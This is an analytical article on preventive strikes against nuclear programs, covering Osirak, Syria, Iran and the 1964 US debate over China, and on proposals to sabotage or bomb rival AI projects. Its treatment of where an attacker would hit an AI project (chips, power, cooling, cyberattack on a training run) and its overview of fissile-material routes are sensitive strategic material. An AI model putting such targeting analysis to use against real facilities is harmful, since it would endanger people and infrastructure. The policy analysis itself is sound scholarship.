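# Preventive strikes on nuclear programs and proposals to sabotage or attack rival AI projects

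## Background: preventive strikes, nuclear programs and AI projects

In a preventive strike, a state attacks a rival to stop it from gaining a new capability. The best-known targets are nuclear programs. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026. Since 2023, several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed similar threats against AI projects, some as deterrence between great powers and others as a last resort for enforcing a treaty. Both subjects raise the question of whether force, or the threat of it, can stop a state or company outside one's control from building a dangerous technology, and at what risk.

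There is a track record of preventive strikes on nuclear programs but not on AI projects. Proposals to sabotage or attack rival AI projects draw on the nuclear record, so they depend largely on whether an AI project resembles a nuclear program in the parts an attacker would have to strike.

### Prevention and preemption

Attacks like these are preventive, though people often call them "preemptive". A preventive attacker expects the military balance to shift against it, often because a rival is about to acquire a powerful weapon, and would rather fight sooner than later. A preemptive attacker tries to forestall an assault it believes to be imminent. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and colleagues, gives Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967 as the archetype of preemption. Its "classic" case of prevention is Israel's 1981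 raid on Osirak, the Iraqi reactor, and it puts the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 in the same category. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for both kinds of attack. The distinction matters in law because a truly preemptive attack can count as self-defense and a preventive one usually cannot.

In the RAND study, the decision to strike first depends on how certain the attacker is that the rival will strike if left alone, and how much better off the attacker expects to be for having moved first. In a preventive case the attacker has to guess at both, because it is weighing a fight now against one that may never come, with an opponent whose future strength it can only estimate. Political damage abroad can also outweigh a real military advantage. The study gives the example of Israel's decision in October 1973 not to strike Egypt first.

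An attack on a reactor under construction or a half-trained AI model is preventive in the first instance, because neither is a weapon. In a kinetic attack, bombs, missiles or drones physically destroy the target. In sabotage, a state damages a program by covert or deniable means, including cyberattack.

### Destroying, deterring and coercing

Bombing a reactor to destroy it is what the economist Thomas Schelling called brute force. In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that brute force deals with an enemy's strength and can ignore the enemy's wishes. The strike can succeed without the owner's agreement. Its success depends on whether the bombs reach the target and how soon the owner manages reconstitution, the rebuilding of a program after an attack, often in hidden or hardened sites.

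A state that wants its rival never to start building needs deterrence, a threat that keeps someone from acting. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, a guide to Schelling's terms for military readers, notes that such a threat can work by punishment (we will hurt you) or by denial (your effort will fail). A threat to wreck a half-built program is mostly a threat of denial. The builder would lose the program and the money spent on it, but this is a weak deterrent if the builder expects to hide the work or to rebuild faster than anyone can bomb. Schelling adds that the target must believe it will escape the harm if it complies. The threat gives a government no reason to stop building if it expects to be bombed either way.

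Coercing a state into an agreement, or into giving up something it has already begun, is harder still. Schelling called this compellence. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds about 35 percent of the time. That figure covers compellent threats in general, so it is a rough guide at best for programs that a government may regard as vital to its survival. Biddle also argues that will usually decides these contests more than raw power does, and that the coercer tends to misjudge the stakes because a demand that looks limited from outside may not look limited to the state that has to give way. An AI treaty would face this problem with every state or developer that stays outside the agreement or refuses its limits.

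One air raid can serve all of these purposes at once, which is part of why arguments about such raids get confused. Schelling wrote that the difference lies as often in the intent as in the instrument. In his comparison, a jail meant to confine criminals succeeds by holding many of them, while one meant to frighten them succeeds when the state has to lock up few. By the same reasoning, a strike that destroys a plant is a success as brute force and also evidence that deterrence had failed.

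### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose nuclei split when slow neutrons hit them and release more neutrons, which can sustain a chain reaction. The most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, updated 2024), the scarcity of weapon-usable material is the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. Attackers have therefore mostly targeted the plants that make it.

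Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant must separate them by their tiny difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Each centrifuge separates only a little, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them together. Ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent. Uranium at 20 percent or above counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is typically 90 percent or more.

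Most of the work of enrichment is done at the lower percentages. One kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 143 kilograms of natural uranium, 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent, or a little over 1 kilogram enriched to 90 percent. Most of the unwanted material is therefore gone by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. Operators can also reconfigure a commercial plant to make weapons-grade material. The enrichment plant is the bottleneck on this route, but it is a difficult target because centrifuge halls can be fairly small, give off little heat and fit underground.

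Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state must make it in a reactor, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Reactors that slow the neutrons with graphite or heavy water, such as North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon, are among the better designs for this. The state must then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. This is chemically easier than enrichment because it separates different elements, but the fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. The bottlenecks are the reactor and the reprocessing plant. A reactor is slow to replace, and its size and the heat it gives off when running make it hard to hide.

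A bomb needs little material, whether it uses plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists the agency's current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fill about half a litre. Once a state has made its material, it can move the stock by truck, and a later strike on the plant would not destroy it.

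### The treaty and the inspectors

The main legal background is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accepts safeguards in Article III, which are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

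Two further provisions weaken the barrier. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which governments have invoked to defend enrichment plants. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. While under inspection, a government can in principle acquire much of what a bomb requires, and then withdraw. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons.

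The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states on 30 June 2025. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the agency has limited ability to verify a country's declared stock independently, and that checking for undeclared activity depends on a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, which most but not all parties have signed. India, Israel and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) records. Israel has bombed other states' reactors while remaining outside the treaty. In all three countries, the agency inspects only the particular items listed in its agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

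Inspectors also supply much of what outsiders know about a nuclear program, and they can lose their access after an attack. The Associated Press reported in *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) that by May 2026 Iran had still not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed the previous June. In November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), members of Iran's parliament were discussing withdrawal from the treaty.

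No treaty caps the building of powerful AI models, and no agency counts AI chips as the IAEA counts uranium.

### How developers build a frontier AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which determine its output for any input. The weights are random at the start of a training run. The developer feeds in text, the model predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer repeats this over trillions of fragments, for weeks or months. In further training, the model works on tasks such as writing code, and a scoring system reinforces whatever led to good results.

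Training and running AI systems takes compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialized chips. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a frontier training run needs "many thousands" of them. The chips have to exchange results constantly during the main phase of training, so developers pack them into data centers with fast internal networks, heavy cooling and a very large electricity supply. An attacker could target the chips, the substation or the cooling plant, or corrupt the training run from inside without a physical attack.

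The weights of the largest models that developers have published openly fit in a file of around a terabyte, small enough for a single commercial drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Developers also save interim copies during training so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware fault. If one of those copies is in another city, destroying the data center interrupts the run but does not erase its progress.

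*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, likens AI chips to uranium because both are physical inputs that states can track and withhold. The comparison fits chips well, since they come from a small number of factories, many of them in Taiwan. It is weaker for the models trained on those chips, because model weights can be copied, while a kilogram of enriched uranium is only ever in one place. The paper also calls for strict security for model weights, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and other "rogue actors".

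### Why some treat superintelligence as a security threat

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and the claim that it would be a threat is a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's attempt to build it endangers everyone else whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival loses control, the harm may spread beyond its borders. If it keeps control, it might gain the means to undo nuclear deterrence, for example by locating submarines or mobile missile launchers that now survive by hiding. They expect that some leaders would then consider sabotage or attacks on data centers, and they propose making that threat explicit in a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction. Preventive attacks were also considered against nuclear rivals. In the early nuclear era Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist,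 proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

Barnett and Scher regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default result of building superintelligence soon. They also warn of misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. They think even a rival with good intentions is a threat, so it matters little who wins the race, and they would prefer an internationally agreed halt. Force would therefore serve a different purpose than it does for Hendrycks and colleagues, who are mainly worried about one state's monopoly, because a halt has to bind every developer, including a state's own.

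Governments have not gone as far in public. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The declaration covered frontier AI in general and proposed no coercive measures. The United States had already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, citing military uses.

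The table compares the practical demands of attacking each of these programs. The row on knowledge is especially important for AI, because Barnett and Scher think a standoff based on threats of sabotage stays stable only while states can see a great deal of one another's projects.

| | Enriched uranium | Plutonium | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | Where the centrifuge halls are, including undeclared ones; how much material exists and where it is | Where the reactor and any reprocessing plant are; how close they are to operating | Which data centers are training what; how capable the model is becoming; where copies of the weights are |
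| What it must hit | Centrifuges, their power supply, the enriched stock | The reactor, the reprocessing plant, any separated plutonium | Chips, power and cooling, or the training run itself through cyberattack |
| What it must keep suppressed | New centrifuges in small or buried sites; any stock that survived | A replacement reactor, and imports of fuel and equipment for it | Replacement chips, training at other sites, copied weights, the developers' know-how |

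## Why a state attacks before its rival is armed

Destroying a reactor or a centrifuge hall is risky for the attacker and expensive for the owner, so both governments should prefer a bargain that gives each side about what it could expect to win by force. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon accepted essentially two explanations for why rational leaders fail to reach such a bargain. The first is that governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their opponents do, and have reason to bluff about both. The second is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its later strength.

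Preventive war is the standard example of a commitment problem, which arises between states because no higher authority can hold governments to their word. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to promise restraint and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise would not hold once the balance of power has shifted.

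That last fact is true of every dispute between states, so it explains very little on its own. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, identified a more specific mechanism, which is a large, rapid shift of power. Power can shift because one side is arming or growing, which can lead to preventive war; because whoever attacks first gains an advantage, which can lead to a preemptive attack; or because the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength, such as a mountain pass. Powell treats these cases as closely related. An enrichment plant is arguably like the mountain pass, because a government that closes its plant in return for lasting rewards will have less to bargain with if the rewards stop.

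### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. One of them, the declining state, would win a war today with probability 0.8, but with probability only 0.3 in the second period, after its rival has armed. A war does 0.2 worth of damage to the declining state, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.8 of a prize worth 2, minus 0.2 in losses from war, or 1.4. If it keeps the peace, the rival can at most hand over everything today, which is worth 1. In the second period the rival is strong and has to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 minus 0.2, or 0.1. Peace is worth at most 1.1, so the declining state attacks.

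Fighting leaves both sides worse off than a deal that gave the declining state 1 in the first period and 0.5 in the second. That deal would be worth 1.5 to the declining state, more than it can expect from fighting. The rival would get 0.5, which is more than the 0.4, minus its own losses, that it can expect from a war now. The deal fails because both sides know in advance that the rival would cut the promised 0.5 to 0.1 in the second period.

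Whether the declining state attacks depends on the size of the shift. If its chance of winning fell only to 0.7, the rival would have to offer it 0.5 in the second period. Peace would then be worth up to 1.5 to the declining state, so it would wait.

A high enough cost of war also makes the declining state wait. At a cost of 0.7, attacking now yields 0.9. Fighting in the second period would yield less than zero, so the rival could offer nothing then, but peace would still be worth up to 1.0 because of today's concessions. A rival that already has a few nuclear weapons could push the cost that high, which is one reason to attack before it has its first bomb.

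The calculation so far assumes the declining state is certain that its rival is arming, but governments rarely are. If the rival is not arming, the declining state's chance of winning stays at 0.8, and peace is worth up to 1 today and 0.6 tomorrow, a total of 1.6. An attack still yields 1.4. If the probability that the rival is arming is *p*, peace is worth up to 1.1*p* + 1.6(1 − *p*), which is less than 1.4 when *p* exceeds 0.4.

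| Cost of war to the declining state | Attack now | Best peace if the rival is arming | Best peace if it is not | Attack pays when the probability of arming exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Never |

At a 40 percent threshold, a government that thought its rival was probably innocent could still do better by attacking. The example also assumes the most generous peace available, in which the rival hands over the whole prize today. A rival that isn't arming has no obvious reason to offer that much, since it only needs to match the 1.4 that the declining state could get by fighting. If it offers exactly 1.4, even a slight suspicion that it is arming makes war the better choice. An innocent state under suspicion therefore has reason to concede more than the military balance requires, or to let inspectors in.

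Two of the assumptions are doubtful for nuclear programs. One is the steep drop from 0.8 to 0.3. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, cites an analysis of more than 200 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001, in which nuclear-armed states had no more success at coercion than other states. Fuhrmann concludes that fear of nuclear blackmail does not justify a strike. But this argument does not address the fear of annihilation, which Israeli leaders in particular have expressed. After the 1981 raid on Osirak, Prime Minister Menachem Begin spoke of "another Holocaust". Even a small probability of annihilation can outweigh a good deal of evidence about blackmail.

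The other assumption is that victory is final. An air raid leaves the rival's government and scientists in place, perhaps with a stronger motive to arm, so the same commitment problem returns once the rival has rebuilt. An attacker that can't remove the government gains only a delay, and the value of that delay depends on what happens during it.

### Hidden programs and the timing of an attack

The example takes the rival's arming as given, but *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models it as the rival government's choice. The paper's main result follows from the same numbers. If the rival does not arm, it gets 0.4, which is what remains of the prize after the declining state takes 1.6. If it arms unnoticed, it gets 0.9. If it arms openly, the declining state attacks, and the rival can expect 0.4 minus its losses from the war. Arming openly is therefore worse for the rival than not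 arming, so the threat of preventive war keeps the peace without being carried out.

A state may arm in secret so that its rivals find out too late to stop it. Rivals know this, so they may strike preventively without conclusive evidence, and their suspicions can be wrong. After the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, investigators found no active nuclear weapons program.

Uncertainty doesn't always push toward war. *Known Unknowns* deals with doubt about whether a rival is arming, while *Peaceful Uncertainty* deals with states that use both sides' past and present capabilities to estimate how far power will shift. Commitment problems still lead to war in the second model, but less often than in models where everyone foresees the shift exactly. A government unsure whether it faces a drop to 0.3 or only to 0.7 has a reason to wait for better information.

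Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that watches a rival's nuclear program over time but sees its progress only imperfectly. Without a deal, the state waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Chance largely determines when the program advances and when the state finds out, so some programs succeed by surprise, and some attacks hit programs that were further from a bomb than the attacker believed. In the model, war no longer occurs once the rival has the weapon, because the shift in power is over and the two sides can bargain over the new balance. Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence fits their model and contradicts earlier studies.

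Bas and Coe model the deals that might prevent such an attack. In their model, a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would happen without it, and it is most likely when a program is either rudimentary or close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, and it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A government that expects a generous late offer has a reason to refuse an early one and keep building.

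The North Korean crisis of 1994 seems to have ended in a late deal. The United States considered an attack after inspectors found irregularities and North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then defense secretary, later wrote that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war". The two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would stay in the treaty and receive reactors for electricity, but the agreement did not last.

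Iran in 2025 had no such deal. CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* describes a shrinking opportunity to stop an Iranian bomb, since diplomacy had stalled and Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade material for one within a week. It also judges that Iran's supreme leader had probably not decided to build one. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), Iranian leaders had already come to see the program as a vulnerability as well as a protection. They tried to reduce tensions while quietly moving closer to a weapon. Israel and the United States attacked anyway, and between 2023 and 2025 Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. A state may be in the most danger when it is close to being able to build a bomb, because its rival can still prevent it but has little time left.

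*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's causes of war to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious.

### Which programs draw attacks

Fuhrmann and his fellow political scientist Sarah Kreps assembled a data set of every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, another state's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in a working version of *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, presented their work as the first large statistical analysis of when states use force to control proliferation. In the published article, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested whether attacks and serious plans were more common where a potential attacker had more to fear. They found support for three influences:

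- The two states had a history of violent conflict.
- The government building the program was highly autocratic.
- The two states had divergent foreign policy interests.

These results fit the bargaining model, because each of these conditions makes a future with an armed rival look worse. They give less support to the model's other prediction, that states are less likely to attack when they expect to suffer more for it. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and that concern about international condemnation did not appear to either.

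Decisions in individual cases often differ from the pattern in the data. In the 1980s Indian leaders repeatedly considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Indira Gandhi approved a plan before the government called it off. Fuhrmann gives fear of international condemnation as one reason. He also writes that the United States held back from bombing North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. The data set may explain some of the mismatch, because it includes serious plans as well as attacks. It counts a government that planned an attack and then abandoned it as willing to attack, and it leaves out governments that feared retaliation too much to make a plan.

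The finding about autocracies also needs careful interpretation. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although several democracies, including Fuhrmann's examples of Australia, Britain, France and India, considered building the bomb or built it. Britain and France were allies of the United States, so nobody would have expected Washington to bomb them whatever their form of government. India is a better test because Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984 but didn't.

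In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their results to Iran. They expected talk of an attack because Iran's government was authoritarian, but thought an actual attack less likely than press coverage implied because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. Israel attacked in 2025, after it and Iran had fired directly on each other's territory in 2024. This sequence is consistent with their theory that past conflict makes an attack more likely, but it also shows that forecasts based on past conflict are of little use when a new conflict can begin within months.

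### Whether attacks slowed programs

In a later study, the same two scholars examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the targets' progress toward a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

Wartime attacks on nuclear programs have varied in their effects. The Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway produced heavy water for Germany's reactor research, and Allied commandos failed in their first attempt to sabotage it. A bombing raid in November 1943 set back production by a few months, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water the following year. Iranian jets did only minor damage to Osirak in 1980. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States hit many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed others, partly because it didn't know they existed.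 Two years later, US cruise missiles hit an Iraqi enrichment plant that the war had left largely intact, and Fuhrmann credits that strike with significantly curtailing one of Iraq's enrichment methods.

Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes by 2012, Israel's raids on Osirak and the Syrian reactor. In both cases, the program depended on one main facility, and the raid followed multiple wars. Bombing also made a program less attractive to foreign suppliers, and France declined to help Iraq after the Osirak raid. Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that an attack on Iran would work, because Iran had spread its program over several sites, relied less on foreign help and had the scientists to rebuild.

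Two successes are weak evidence, because even if a strike on a single-site program had only an even chance of success, two in a row would still happen a quarter of the time. The two cases are also not independent. The same country carried out both strikes and chose targets it expected to be able to destroy, so its successes are weak evidence about how strikes would have gone against the programs it left alone.

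Studies also count the attacks differently. The Belfer Center's *Preventing Proliferation* lists nine cases from 1942 onward, while Fuhrmann and Kreps counted 16. The Belfer list combines several years of raids on the German heavy water supply into one entry and includes the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It marks the targets as destroyed in six of the nine cases. One of those is the four-day US and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, but Fuhrmann found only one target in that campaign with any relevance to Iraq's nuclear program. Whether an attack delayed a bomb is much harder to measure than whether it destroyed its target, because nobody can observe how fast the program would have advanced without the attack.

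Sixteen attacks are enough to refute the claim that bombing never delays a program, or that it reliably stops one, but they are too few to support a percentage for the next case. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) covers an attack that falls outside both samples. It hit a dispersed program, the kind for which the earlier record offers the least guidance.

In the 16 cases, the attacks that caused delay came well before a bomb was imminent, when an attacker has the weakest legal case and is most likely to be censured. In Bas and Coe's model, the watching state waits until success seems near, so that it doesn't fight over a program that might have stalled by itself. Waiting gives it better evidence but makes the program harder to set back, because by then there may be more sites and more trained people, and some of the material may already exist.

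### The United States and China, 1963–64

In the early 1960s, US officials expected China to become the fifth nuclear power. President John F. Kennedy was deeply worried, partly because he thought China's form of government and ideological fervor would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. His options included using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland, according to Fuhrmann, who draws on a 2000 reconstruction of the debate by the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson.

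Kennedy also hoped for Soviet help, since Moscow and Beijing had fallen out. In July 1963 he sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, and told him to sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about China, including possible action against its nuclear program. Khrushchev played down the danger and showed no interest.

The case for a strike weakened further under Lyndon Johnson. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, an official on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, examined the possible grounds for attacking Chinese facilities. He expected a Chinese arsenal to remain small and vulnerable to American retaliation for years, so he thought Beijing was unlikely to use it first. An attack might miss facilities that US intelligence had not found, and even a successful one would delay the program by only a few years. He weighed that delay against great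 political costs and serious military risks.

In the worked example's terms, Kennedy feared a drop to something like 0.3, while the State Department paper described one closer to 0.7. These views called for opposite decisions even if everyone agreed on the probability that China was arming, which by 1964 was hardly in doubt. Attacking was also dangerous, even though China had no bomb. Its army had fought American troops in Korea little more than a decade earlier, and an attack could have started another land war in Asia.

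On 15 September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers recommended against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, preferring to let a Chinese test go ahead. They left open the possibility of striking China's nuclear facilities if war broke out for some other reason, and they wanted to ask Moscow again about joint action. The Soviet ambassador was no more interested than Khrushchev had been. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

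Five years later, during border clashes with China, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities itself. By then China had nuclear weapons, and Moscow also held back.

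## Bombing a single reactor: Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

One reason US officials gave for not attacking China's nuclear program in 1964 was that bombers might miss undiscovered facilities. Israel had simpler targets in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Each program depended on one unfinished reactor, which Israel destroyed in a single air raid. Iraq then built a secret weapons program far larger than its earlier one, while Syria never rebuilt. Advocates of preventive strikes have long treated the raid on Iraq as their best evidence, although its effect on Iraq's progress toward a bomb is still disputed.

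### The reactor France sold to Iraq

Iraq got its first reactor from the Soviet Union in 1968 and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year. By 1971 it was considering nuclear weapons because it feared that Israel had them. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Iraq then tried to buy a graphite-moderated French reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell a 70-megawatt research reactor and a smaller companion, together known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

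Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium. Its core sat in a pool of ordinary water, which absorbs neutrons and leaves few available to turn uranium-238 into plutonium. The original fuel was 93 percent uranium-235, so it contained very little uranium-238. To make plutonium in quantity, Iraq would have had to place other uranium in or around the core, then remove and reprocess it.

The fuel was weapons-grade. In the late 1970s France tried to substitute a new fuel called Caramel, which was enriched to only 7 percent and useless in a bomb. Iraq objected, and Caramel was not yet on the market. In 1980 France shipped about 12 kilograms of the original fuel, less than half of the IAEA's significant quantity.

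The reactor was under safeguards. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports, and Iraq had agreed to let them inspect it until 1989. IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. The agency had not yet settled the detailed inspection plan at the time of the raid, though Reiter thinks it would have installed cameras before the reactor started.

### From sabotage to an air raid

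Israel first tried to stop the project through diplomacy and sabotage. It filed a false laser patent to mislead Arab researchers, and in April 1979 its agents bombed reactor components in France that were awaiting shipment to Iraq. The explosion damaged the components but did not destroy them, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, and France went ahead with delivery. Israeli agents may also have killed three engineers working for the Iraqi program, one Egyptian and two Iraqi.

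Iran attacked next, in September 1980, in the first days of the Iran-Iraq War. Its jets bombed the nuclear center and a power station, cutting Baghdad's electricity for several days. The CIA judged that they had hit only secondary buildings at the nuclear site. Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the plant was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed and could still reach the fuel, and the IAEA later accounted for all of it.

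After failing to persuade France or the United States to halt construction, Prime Minister Menachem Begin decided to bomb the reactor. The heads of Israel's military intelligence and of the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, pressed him to call off the raid. His government argued that it had to act before the reactor started, because an attack on a running reactor would spread fallout over Baghdad. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the wreckage in 1982, rejected the claim about fallout. If he was right, Israel could have waited to see whether Iraq tried to divert nuclear material for weapons.

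On 7 June 1981 eight American-made F-16s flew over Jordan and Saudi Arabia and bombed the larger reactor, destroying it in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, but no Israelis. Israel announced the raid, and the UN Security Council condemned it.

### Could Osirak have produced a bomb?

Israel claimed that its 1981 raid on Osirak set Iraq's nuclear program back by at least a decade. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the delay was as much as 15 years. Reiter argues that the raid caused no substantial delay, since Iraq was unlikely to produce a bomb using Osirak.

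Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made vary widely. The table shows how long it would have taken under each estimate to make 8 kilograms, the IAEA's "significant quantity", if nobody had interfered.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
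| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid, 2004 | 25 kg | About 4 months |

The CIA said that a blanket of uranium around the core could raise plutonium output to 10 kilograms a year, but it doubted that Iraq could build one without the IAEA or the French noticing. The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for a single warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

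By every estimate in the table, a reactor that started in 1982 and ran undisturbed would have made 8 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1990. The reactor's design is therefore not enough to support Reiter's argument. He also has to show that someone would have noticed and stopped the diversion.

His evidence for that is fairly strong. Producing enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods, each about a meter long, in and out of the pool. Operators would have had to rearrange the core, shut the reactor down and falsify the records, with French technicians in the building. Producing the plutonium would also have used more fuel than research, and France supplied the fuel.

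Critics of the inspections, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, replied that Iraq could invent reasons to keep inspectors away, as it had in 1980. Iraq could also have moved plutonium between visits, or used wartime blackouts to disable the cameras. These methods would have worked better against inspectors than against the supplier, since French officials could notice the extra demand for fuel without witnessing a violation. But this safeguard depended on France being willing to cut off a valuable customer, and Iraq had promised French technicians access only until 1989.

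### The secret program that followed

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the history of Iraq's nuclear program. She found that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. According to the Arms Control Association, she described Iraq's efforts before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". The program still needed facilities outside international inspection, steady political direction and a basic organization.

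In September 1981, three months after the strike, Iraq set up a secret nuclear program with its own organization, staff and funding. Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had detained since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. By Jafar's account, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent, and that the goal was now to build a bomb in secret.

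The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar persuaded Saddam Hussein to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would reveal Iraq's intentions. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was a ruin while Iraq worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse their plants, hide sources of heat and build walls that would blow out under bombing and leave the structure standing. The program that replaced the reactor had no foreign inspectors, although foreigners had visited the reactor every day before Israel destroyed it.

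Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are shaky. They rest on Jafar's memoir and on Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, called Hamza a "professional liar", and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him, concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate. The figures also don't separate annual spending from totals. The growth itself is better established than its size, because other Iraqi scientists also described a much greater effort after the raid.

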